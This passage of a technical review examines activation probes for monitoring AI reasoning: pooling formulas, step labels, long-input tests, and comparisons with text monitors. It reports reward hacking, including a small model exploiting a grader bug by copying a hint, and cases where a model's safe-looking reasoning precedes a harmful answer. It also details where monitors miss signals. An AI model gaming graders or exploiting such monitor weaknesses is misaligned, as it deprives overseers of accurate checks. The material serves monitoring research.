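| Attention weighting | $\sum_t \exp(q \cdot h_t)\, s_t \,/\, \sum_t \exp(q \cdot h_t)$ |

The cumulative maximum is the highest score so far. In the moving average, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight on old tokens shrinks, and a monitor usually uses the highest value the average reaches. The rolling mean averages the scores in a window of $w$ tokens. Attention weighting uses a learned vector $q$ to give some tokens more influence than others.

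Suppose a probe gives six tokens the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table shows each method's result at each token, with $\alpha$ = 0.5, a window of two tokens, and attention that gives the third and fourth tokens four times the weight of the others.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 (last) |
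| Mean so far | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 (last) |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 (last) |
| Moving average | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 (highest) |
| Two-token mean | – | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.85 (highest) |
| Attention weighting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 (last) |

So the same six readings can give a step score anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. The example averages probabilities because they are easier to follow. Many real monitors average the raw scores $w \cdot h + b$ and then apply the sigmoid, which would give 0.30 here instead of 0.35.

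Now suppose 594 more tokens follow, all scoring 0.1. The mean falls to 0.10 and the attention-weighted score to 0.11, so both have nearly lost the signal. The maximum stays at 0.90, the best two-token window at 0.85 and the highest moving average at 0.64.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives a formula that helps to explain the difference. A monitor can update an attention-weighted score $A$ at each new token without storing the earlier activations:

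$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(s_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q \cdot h_i)}$$

Setting $\beta_t = 1/t$ gives the ordinary mean, and keeping $\beta_t$ constant gives the exponential moving average. With the mean and with attention, the total weight keeps growing, so new tokens usually count for less and less, while the moving average always gives the newest token the same weight.

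The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless trace has a 6% chance of setting off the alarm at 592 tokens and an 86% chance at 20,000. Requiring two such tokens in a row would cut the 86% to about 0.02%. The real benefit is smaller because neighbouring tokens share most of their context, but fewer false alarms are the reason for averaging over a short window before taking the maximum.

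### From tokens to steps

To score a reasoning step, a monitor can pool the readings of the tokens inside it, but a step boundary can split a signal between two steps. If the six tokens in the example formed two three-token steps, the mean readings would be 0.37 and 0.33, and neither step would stand out. A two-token window across the boundary would still average 0.85, and the monitor can assign that value to the step where the window ends.

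Alfano and colleagues scored each labelled chunk of a conversation by its highest token score, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation. A chunk can include both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that led to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct. Training the probe on chunk labels instead of one label per trace made it better at locating harm in all three comparisons, but worse at telling whether a trace contained harm anywhere. Step labels are therefore the better choice for step scores when a builder can get them.

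When only the whole exchange has a label, the training has to work out which tokens the label is about. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic handled this for probes that check Claude's answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. A harmful exchange often starts with an innocent passage that could equally well begin a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on such passages. Their method first averages the raw scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and then weights the prediction error $\ell$ at each token:

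$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(\bar z_t, y), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t / \tau)}{\sum_{i} \exp(\bar z_{i} / \tau)}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. If three positions in a harmful exchange have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, and $\tau$ is 1, the last one receives 98.7% of the weight. The probe can then treat the first two positions as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the position closest to a false alarm.

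In their tests on recorded jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained without the smoothing or the weighting. Adding either one made attacks succeed less often, and adding both worked best. In deployment, the 16-token average is replaced by an exponential moving average, which needs to store only one number between tokens.

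### Pooling on reasoning traces

The most direct evidence for reasoning models comes from Chrabąszcz and colleagues. They trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be harmful from activations over the prompt and the reasoning. They tested seven models, which were a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models. Averaged over all models and four kinds of training data, taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUROC of 92.5%, taking the mean gave 91.3%, and using only the last token gave 72.0%. The last token did worse than both alternatives in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

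One kind of training data was especially easy to produce. The researchers inserted prompts and responses that already had harmfulness labels into a fixed template. The template introduces a conversation, warns that the response may be harmful, and ends with "The above content is". Because the model only reads this text, nobody has to generate or label reasoning traces. The table shows the average AUROC over the seven models for each kind of data.

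| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with prompt and response | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Template with response only | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Conversations without a template | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| The model's own prompts and reasoning | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

The paper calls the results with templates nearly as good as those with the model's own reasoning. This is fair for mean pooling, where the gap is about 2 points. For the maximum, the gap is 1 point on the Llama and Qwen models but 11 points on the two Gemma models. Leaving the prompt out of the template made the results clearly worse. Templates look like a good way to build a first probe, provided that someone then checks it on real traces from the same model.

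The training data also seems to explain some of the last token's poor performance. A template always ends on the same words, while a reasoning trace can end on almost anything. With training on real reasoning, the last token scores 10 points below the mean instead of 23. The gap is still large, and the comparison is fair because both methods used the same type of classifier.

The comparison between mean and maximum is harder to interpret. The maximum was used with a different classifier, a neural network of 46 to 86 million parameters, so its lead of about one point may have little to do with pooling. The traces were also short, which limits how much a mean can dilute a signal. The researchers preferred the maximum mostly because it separated the classes more sharply, with a median score of 0.80 for harmful responses and 0.005 for harmless ones. Attention weighting made little difference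 on most tests, but on one dataset it reduced the AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter model from 72.5% to 47.1%.

Numerical precision can affect results as much as the choice of pooling formula. In an earlier version of the paper, mean pooling scored close to chance because the evaluation used 16-bit numbers. The classifier compared two values in the thousands that differed by about 1, and rounding erased the difference. Anyone who runs a probe at low precision should check that it reproduces its full-precision scores.

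### Probe trajectories

A pooled score at the end of a trace says nothing about how it got there. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore kept the whole series of scores, which they call the probe trajectory. Their trajectories use a version of the cumulative maximum that can fall as well as rise. For each layer, a small network $\phi$ turns every activation into a list of features. The probe keeps the highest value so far of each feature, and only then computes a score:

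$$u_t = \max_{i \le t} \phi(h_i), \qquad s_t = w \cdot u_t + b$$

Suppose a feature for harmful detail has weight 1, a feature for refusal has weight −1, and $b$ is zero. If the first token has features (2, 0) and the second has (1, 3), the stored values go from (2, 0) to (2, 3), and the score drops from 2 to −1. A cumulative maximum of the scores would have stayed at 2 and hidden the shift toward refusal.

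They computed 55 features of each trajectory, including the final score, the overall slope, the largest drop from a peak and the longest run above 0.7. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then used these features to predict whether the answer would be harmful. They compared the forest with the static probe, which is the same probe's score at the end of the reasoning, across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

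| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average change with trajectory features | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | +21.7 points | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80% | 29 | +6.8 points | 22 | 0 |
| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 17 | 14 |

The 21.7-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, partly because some of the static probes were worse than guessing. One Gemma model's probe had an AUROC of 30.7% on a dataset it was not trained on. Trajectory features raised this to 80.2%, but reversing the probe's scores would have given 69.3%. The random forest was also trained on real reasoning traces labelled by what the model went on to do, while the probe was trained only on templates, so some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from the shape of the trajectory.

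Even so, the method can adapt a weak probe to new data with a few thousand labelled trajectories, after which accuracy levelled off. For harmfulness, the most useful features described where the score settled near the end. A standard public set of time-series features worked about as well as the 55 handmade ones. The benefit is less dependable for predicting mistakes in mathematics. It averaged 6.3 points on unseen problem categories from the same collection, but for the Llama and Qwen models it disappeared when the classifier was applied to another collection.

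### What happens on very long inputs

For inputs much longer than these traces, the best comparison of pooling methods is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and set their thresholds on short prompts too. They then tested the probes on long prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

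| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Trained and run with maxima | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling-window attention, run with maxima | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention over the whole prompt, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

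The mean and ordinary attention missed the request among hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens. The moving average found it but raised many false alarms. This makes sense because its $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives half the weight to the newest token, so it behaves almost like a maximum. A smaller $\alpha$ would smooth more, but the paper does not test one on these data.

Rolling-window attention keeps both error rates low. It calculates an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

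$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)}$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and $v$ is a learned vector that turns it into a score. The probe has ten such pairs of $q$ and $v$. In the version that uses maxima, the probe adds up the highest single-token score from each pair. The two versions did not differ significantly in overall error. The test set had at most 436 long attacks, so the difference between 1.73% and 3.03% is at most about six prompts.

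Ordinary attention did at least as well after training on long prompts, which suggests that it had failed because of its training rather than a lack of capacity. But that training cost 22 times as much. Thresholds also contribute to the problem, because a score that shifts with length needs a threshold set on inputs of similar length.

The researchers tested probes only on prompts, not on reasoning or any other output, and did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a response. In any long sequence, averaging the token scores dilutes a brief signal, and taking the maximum makes a false alarm more likely. But the error rates do not carry over to reasoning, because the attacks hid one explicit request among unrelated code, whereas a harmful plan in a reasoning trace may be spread over many steps, each only slightly suspicious. A ten-token window could miss such a plan.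 Reasoning traces are also usually far shorter than 900,000 tokens, so averaging should fail less completely on them.

Alfano and colleagues come closer to testing long reasoning, since their conversations include the model's reasoning along with its tool calls and replies. Their probe uses a recurrent network instead of a pooling formula. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, it flagged 0.56%, compared with 0.65% for a probe that scored each token separately and 1.62% for one with attention over the whole session. All three thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in the validation data. The recurrent probe was also the best at locating harm late in a conversation, though every method got worse as the conversation grew. It located harm better than the token-by-token probe only with more than about 10,000 labelled chunks.

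### Choosing a method

A short rolling window, about as long as the signal, is the safest default for a brief signal such as one sentence that states an intention to deceive. In the six-token example, a two-token window reaches 0.85, but a ten-token window whose other tokens are harmless would reach only 0.25. A plain maximum is reasonable for single steps or short traces, which have few tokens that could cause a false alarm.

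The mean of each step, or a moving average with a small $\alpha$, suits a sustained signal, such as reasoning that stays on a harmful task for several paragraphs. Isolated spikes have little effect on either, and the step means can also show whether the model is moving towards or away from the harmful task.

On a very long trace, averaging all the readings is a poor choice unless the property is present almost throughout. The maximum of rolling means is a better starting point, with the threshold set on harmless traces of similar length. Running a short window and a long one side by side makes sense if the harm could be either brief or spread out, although using two alarms also produces more false alarms. A recurrent probe may do better than these methods, but it needs far more labelled steps than most builders will have at first.

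## Testing whether the readings predict what the model does

A probe can classify labelled sentences accurately and still predict the model's behaviour poorly. A direct test is to stop the reasoning partway, have the model answer from there, and check whether the probe's score predicted that answer. Chan and colleagues ran this test after every sentence of the reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning after each sentence

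Their protocol has five steps:

1. Give the model a harmful prompt and let it write out its reasoning.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences $t_1, \dots, t_n$.
3. For each $i$, keep only the first $i$ sentences and make the model answer from there.
4. Have a separate evaluator model label each answer $y_i$ as safe or harmful.
5. Train a probe to predict $y_i$ from the activation at the last token of sentence $i$, and test it on prompts it has not seen.

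Suppose a trace has five sentences, and the model would refuse if it stopped reasoning after any of the first three but comply if it stopped after the fourth or fifth. The first three sentences are then labeled safe and the last two harmful, instead of all five being labeled harmful.

The number of extra runs is large and grows with the reasoning limit. Given 313 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 10,263 separate answers when its reasoning was limited to 500 tokens and 74,926 when the limit was 4,000.

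A single answer per cut is also a noisy label. If a model would refuse 60% of the time after a given sentence, even a perfect probe will be wrong about that sentence in 40% of runs. To reduce this noise in one test, Ivanova and colleagues generate 50 continuations from each cut and keep only the cuts where at least 45 give the same answer. This makes the labels reliable but removes the cuts with mixed answers, which are probably the hardest to predict.

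### Chan and colleagues' results

Chan and colleagues tested five open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three came from the s1.1 series, which was trained to reason on 1,000 science and mathematics examples, and two were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. None had further safety training, and they often complied with harmful requests. The prompts came from the StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench collections.

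The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Safe answers are the positive class, so recall is the share of safe answers that the monitor lets through, and precision is the share of the answers it lets through that are safe. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model with 500 tokens of reasoning.

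| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained on the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| The collection's own harmfulness classifier, reading the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe performed best on all three collections. On StrongReject, its F1 was the highest for all five models, by 6 to 17 points. It worked with as few as 50 training examples. Its F1 stayed around 70 as the reasoning got longer, while the text classifiers got slightly worse.

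An F1 of 69 is still far too low for a usable alarm. Suppose that 270 of 1,000 answers are safe and that the monitor identifies safe answers with 69% precision and 69% recall. It would catch about 88% of the harmful answers, but it would also flag 31% of the safe ones.

GPT-4.1-nano is a weak baseline, so a smaller comparison with people and stronger models is useful. Seven computer science graduate students read 60 traces and predicted whether each answer would be safe. Those who had seen no labelled examples averaged an F1 of 57, while those who had studied 100 averaged 52 and agreed with each other less. In interviews, the students with examples said they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal", which turned out not to help. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, scored higher than both groups and GPT-4.1, which had the examples in its prompt. The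 exact ranking could easily change in a repeat, because there were only 60 traces, of which perhaps 16 led to safe answers.

The evidence for the probe is weaker when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. For the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a harmfulness classifier that checked the reasoning paragraph by paragraph scored 61.1 and the probe scored 54.2. On two of the other four models, the text classifiers were within a point of the probe. The text classifiers' thresholds had been set for judging answers, not for predicting them from reasoning, so some of the probe's lead in F1 may come from a better threshold. Retuning those thresholds might close much of the gap on these three models.

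### How early a probe can tell

The same data can show whether a probe gives advance warning. Chan and colleagues tested whether a probe given only part of the reasoning could predict the answer the model would give many sentences later. They report that a probe given the first 20 sentences can predict an answer as many as 50 sentences ahead. The accuracy is moderate, however. When predicting 50 sentences ahead, probes given 30 to 40 sentences reached an F1 of about 50 to 60, and those given five or fewer reached 35 to 40.

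Surprisingly, probes trained only to predict the immediate answer predicted later answers better than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because whether the model will comply is often determined early in its reasoning. The amount of training data could also explain part of the difference, because each prompt provides one example per sentence for the immediate answer but only one for a fixed distance ahead.

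Much of the early signal comes from the prompt. In a further test, the probe's F1 was already about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, and it rose to between 75 and 80 by the end. Similarly, the trajectory classifiers of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, which also use the readings over the prompt, had an AUROC for harmful answers of 90.6% with the first 5% of the reasoning and 94.4% with all of it. Reports of early detection should therefore include what a probe can predict from the prompt alone.

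For easy questions, the reasoning may not change the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes on activations from before the reasoning started, in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 98.8% on questions about anachronisms and at least 99.3% on social questions. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most, the AUROC was between 69% and 88%.

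*Reasoning Theater* extends this to much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). It compared three ways of predicting the model's multiple-choice answer at each point in the reasoning: a probe with attention weighting, interrupting the model to make it answer, and a text monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer long before the text monitor did. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together.

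The paper compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in rate was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions, so even on hard questions the text sometimes lagged well behind the probe.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the text monitor. Its instructions let it reply "N/A" when the reasoning had not yet indicated an answer, so that it would not solve the question itself. It therefore measured when the text revealed an answer, which is later than when a clever reader could have guessed it.

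On these ordinary exam questions, a probe is furthest ahead of the text where the model needs the reasoning least. The GPQA result suggests that when a harmful task requires long reasoning, evidence of harm will often build up in the activations at about the same pace as in the text.

### Reward hacking, token by token

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking at every token. They trained two adapters for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour and can be switched on or off. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game the grading method.

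The monitor reads the last four layers. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the activation into features, principal component analysis compresses them, and a logistic regression estimates the probability $p_{t,l}$ that token $t$ comes from the hack adapter. The monitor averages these probabilities over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of tokens in the reasoning, or in the answer if there is no reasoning, and over the set $\mathcal{L}$ of layers:

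$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_{t,l}$$

The monitor flags the response if the result is at least 0.5. To test the monitor on models not used to train it, Wilhelm and colleagues trained further adapters on mixtures of the two datasets. They compared the monitor's flags with GPT-4o's classification of whether each answer gamed the grading. The table gives the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for answers without written reasoning.

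| Reward-hacking examples in the adapter's training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers GPT-4o labeled as hacks. If that share were 80% for some adapter, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

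The researchers then had the models reason for 64 to 512 tokens and plotted the average probability over time. It was high early and then declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. Falcon's pattern resembled Qwen's when its adapter was trained on few reward-hacking examples and was more even when the adapter was trained on many. Each family's pattern was similar at all four reasoning lengths, so a monitor that covered only the first part of the reasoning might work for Llama and fail for Qwen.

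The training labels record which adapter was running, not what the model was doing at a given step. Every token from the hack adapter counts as reward hacking, even in an honest sentence. The two adapters were also trained on different kinds of text, so the classifier may partly detect writing style. The curves show when the adapters are easiest to tell apart, which may not be when the model starts to game the task.

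The mixed adapters make it somewhat harder for a monitor to score well just by recognising the adapter, because the same adapter can produce both honest and hacked answers. Measuring AUROC within a single adapter would be a better test, because recognising the adapter would not help at all. The truncation protocol would also work here. It cuts the reasoning after each sentence, has the model answer, and uses a judge to decide whether that answer exploits the grading.

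### When the reasoning looks safe and the answer is harmful

The case for reading activations is strongest when a model's written reasoning looks safe but its answer is harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 such cases. The static probe caught 38.4% of them and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both used thresholds that flagged 5% of the safe answers in the same dataset.

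The probes caught about 40% of these cases, whereas random flagging would have caught 5%, so the activations clearly carry some information about them. But the same probes had an AUROC above 90% for most models on the full WildGuardMix test set, which shows that a good average score can hide poor performance on the cases that justify using a probe.

It is also unclear how much better 40% is than what a good text monitor would achieve. The researchers selected these cases because one text classifier had found nothing wrong with the reasoning, and they compared only the two activation monitors on them. Another reader might have found some of the same text suspicious, such as the model's plan for "harmless" prank calls.

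Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared probes with text monitors on the full test set. The monitors were three language models that read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 75 to 88%, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. A mean-pooled probe trained only on templates scored 6 to 20 points higher for every reasoning model.

Part of the probes' lead over the language models may come from the labels. The WildGuard classifier labeled which answers were harmful, and both it and the probes were trained on the WildGuardMix dataset. The language models judged harm only by their own standards, and they lost points wherever those standards differed from WildGuard's.

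### What probes add to a text monitor

The main objection to using probes to detect reward hacking on tasks with checkable answers is that the output already reveals it. In a small experiment that shows how this can happen, a researcher trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic, using a grader with a deliberate bug that made it also accept the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

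The model found the bug only after the researcher printed the wrong number in the prompt as a hint, showed an example of copying it, and made the arithmetic harder. It then learned within about five training steps to copy the hint every time. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 99.8%, but comparing the answer with the hint caught every case. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe was close to chance at 56.5%.

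The researcher next tried to produce a harder-to-see hack by requiring the model to show several steps of working. The model never learned to fake the steps, and its honest accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. A probe is most useful for detecting hidden hacks, and this set-up produced none. But the experiment used one tiny model on a toy task, and larger models can disguise far more.

Ivanova and colleagues provide the best reply, with nine tasks on which a text monitor based on GPT-5.2 falls short on unfamiliar data. Most of the tasks use reasoning by Qwen3-32B. For seven of them, the score is the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly passed. Random guessing scores 0.25 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Unfamiliar data usually means test questions from a different source. For the first two tasks in the table, the training examples come from a different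 source instead, and the test questions stay the same.

| Task | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes far ahead | Probes above 90% AUROC, text monitor worse than chance |
| Will a repeatedly corrected Gemma model issue a command to delete itself? | Linear and autoencoder probes ahead | The same, though AUROCs are similar |
| Will this reasoning make the model report more or less confidence afterwards? | Nothing above 0.48 | All near chance |
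| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | Text monitor 0.83, linear probe 0.81 | Both fall to about chance |
| Did a hint from a "Stanford professor" sway it? | Text monitor 0.77, linear probe 0.66 | Attention probe 0.67, text monitor without examples 0.46 |
| Is this an unusual answer for the model? | Text monitor ahead of probes | Most methods barely above chance |
| Is this reasoning unusually long for the question? | Text monitor ahead of most probes | Text monitor still strong |
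| How undecided is the model at this point? | Attention probe explains 42% of the variation, text monitor 25% | All worse than predicting the average |
| Which earlier sentences does the answer depend on? | No method does well | Not tested separately |

Methods other than language models did best on six of the nine tasks. The clearest result is for predicting when the reasoning will stop. Qwen often states an answer and then checks it, so the text looks finished long before it is. The text monitors predicted in nearly every case that the reasoning would end, while the probes could distinguish real endings from apparent ones. The researchers matched positive and negative examples by length, so the probes could not succeed just by detecting how much the model had already written.

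The best methods on unfamiliar data in those six tasks included a word-count classifier, which sees only the text. It held up better than the probes when detecting the influence of a user's opinion. Much of the advantage over GPT-5.2 therefore comes from learning the specific task from labelled examples. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that probes are better monitors in general. They chose the tasks because text monitors struggled with them, and most are unlike anything a deployed monitor would have to detect.

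Jiao and Anderson found the same thing with agents. On transcripts from the same collections as its training data, their single-layer probe led the best existing text-based safety classifier by 18 points of macro-F1. On collections left out of training, the lead shrank to 1.5 points. They also fine-tuned the whole underlying model as a text classifier on the same examples. It did about as well as the probe but took much more compute to train.

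They did find one kind of information that was in the activations but missing from the verdict. They used pairs of transcripts with identical messages and final actions, where only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, making one transcript unsafe. Three safety classifiers did no better than chance at choosing the unsafe one, but a direction inside the same classifiers ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the changed description was for a tool that the agent never used, the direction no longer separated the pairs, as expected if it reflects the safety of the action.

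*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, late 2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the original run, using four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of 12 to 32 billion parameters. The monitor had to detect whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer to a moral question. The monitor was an adapter that switched on only after the answer, so it could read everything the model had computed without changing it.

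They then trained the same kind of monitor on altered versions of each conversation. One version paraphrased the prompt, another kept the exact words but put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third added a system prompt. All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives their AUROC.

| What the monitor uses | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
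|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own view, without training | 64% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| Only the model's confidence in its answer | 92% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Paraphrased conversation | 88% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| Same words in a single message | 95% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Same words with a system prompt added | 95% | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Original run | 96% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

The original activations performed best every time, but they beat the strongest altered version by at most 1.4 points. Most of the monitor's success therefore came from information that the same model can reconstruct by rereading the transcript. An outside text monitor might not do as well, because every version still used the monitored model's activations. The model's confidence in its answer, a single number, was nearly as good as a trained monitor.

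The original run mattered more for answers that depended on the exact wording of the question. Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these than on the other cases, and the confidence score's AUROC was up to 27.5 points lower. The monitor that used activations from the original run did best for all four models, often by a wider margin than before.

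Oldfield and colleagues switched reasoning off and allowed only two answers, so the original activations may have a larger advantage on long reasoning traces, or none. A builder can test this by running the same comparison on such traces, with a text classifier trained on the same labels and the model's own confidence as additional baselines. If the probe doesn't beat them, the main reason left to use it is that it takes little compute.

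## The cost of reading many layers in real time

The probe's arithmetic is the smallest overhead in activation monitoring, and it takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run a second language model as the monitor. Getting activations out of the serving engine (the software that runs a model for many users at once) adds much more overhead, and storing them can too. A builder can avoid most of the overhead from both by choosing carefully where to compute the scores.

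### Compute, copying and storage

Suppose someone puts a linear probe on each of the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each probe takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so together they need

$$2 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \approx 1.3 \text{ million operations per token}$$

The model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 140 billion operations. The probes add roughly 0.001% to that. Their weights take up 1.3 MB of memory, compared with 140 GB for the model's.

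Copying the activations out is far more demanding. The 80 layers produce 1.3 MB per token, so an engine generating 10,000 tokens per second across all its users would have to send out 13 GB per second. Data usually leaves a GPU over a PCIe link, which can carry about 32 GB per second in one direction on an Nvidia A100 and 64 GB on an H100. A model this large also runs on several GPUs, which can share the load, so generation alone would not overwhelm the links.

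Prompt processing is harder to keep up with because the model handles thousands of tokens at once. If the engine processes 8,192 prompt tokens in one step, the 80 layers produce 10.7 GB of activations. Moving that much data over a 32 GB/s link takes a third of a second, during which the model could be working on the next step.

Storing the activations also takes a lot of space: at 26 GB per 20,000-token trace, 10,000 tokens per second adds up to about 1.1 petabytes a day. Storing only one layer would still take 14 terabytes a day.

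Copying activations should add relatively less overhead in large models, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations per layer but roughly quadruples the computation. Most published tests use models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they may overstate the relative overhead for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Scoring on the GPU

The GPU can avoid almost all of this traffic by computing each layer's score as soon as the layer has run and sending out only the result, since a linear probe turns 8,192 numbers into one.

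| What leaves the GPU | Per token | Per second, at 10,000 tokens per second | Per 20,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB | 26 GB |
| Activations of one layer | 16 KB | 164 MB | 328 MB |
| 80 scores | 160 bytes | 1.6 MB | 3.2 MB |
| One combined score | 2 bytes | 20 KB | 40 KB |

The GPU should also discard the activations quickly, because keeping them for a whole trace would leave less memory for other users' requests. It already stores a key-value cache, which holds the information about earlier tokens that attention reuses. For this model the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, and the activations of all 80 layers would take four times as much.

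Pooling does not require storing old activations either. With the update rule from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, attention weighting needs only two stored numbers per attention head, and a rolling window needs only its last few values.

A new probe requires activations, so it can't run on old scores alone. But the text of a trace takes only about 100 KB, and running the model over it again reproduces the activations apart from small rounding differences. Storing the text of every trace, along with raw activations for a small sample, will usually be enough.

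### Why fast engines make activations hard to reach

Most research code runs on PyTorch, a programming library that lets users attach a hook to a layer. A hook is a function that runs whenever the layer finishes and can copy the layer's output. Several techniques that make serving engines fast interfere with hooks.

Compiled execution graphs make it harder to read activations during inference. The inference engine records a fixed sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for every step, without returning to the Python code where a monitoring hook would run. Compilers also merge neighbouring operations, so some intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory. A monitoring tool has to turn these optimisations off or make copying the activations part of the recorded sequence.

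Including the copy in the sequence can slightly change the model's output, because a merged operation may keep more precision than the version that writes out its intermediate result. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reading the residual stream left the output identical bit for bit, but reading the queries and keys inside the attention layers changed it at 16-bit precision.

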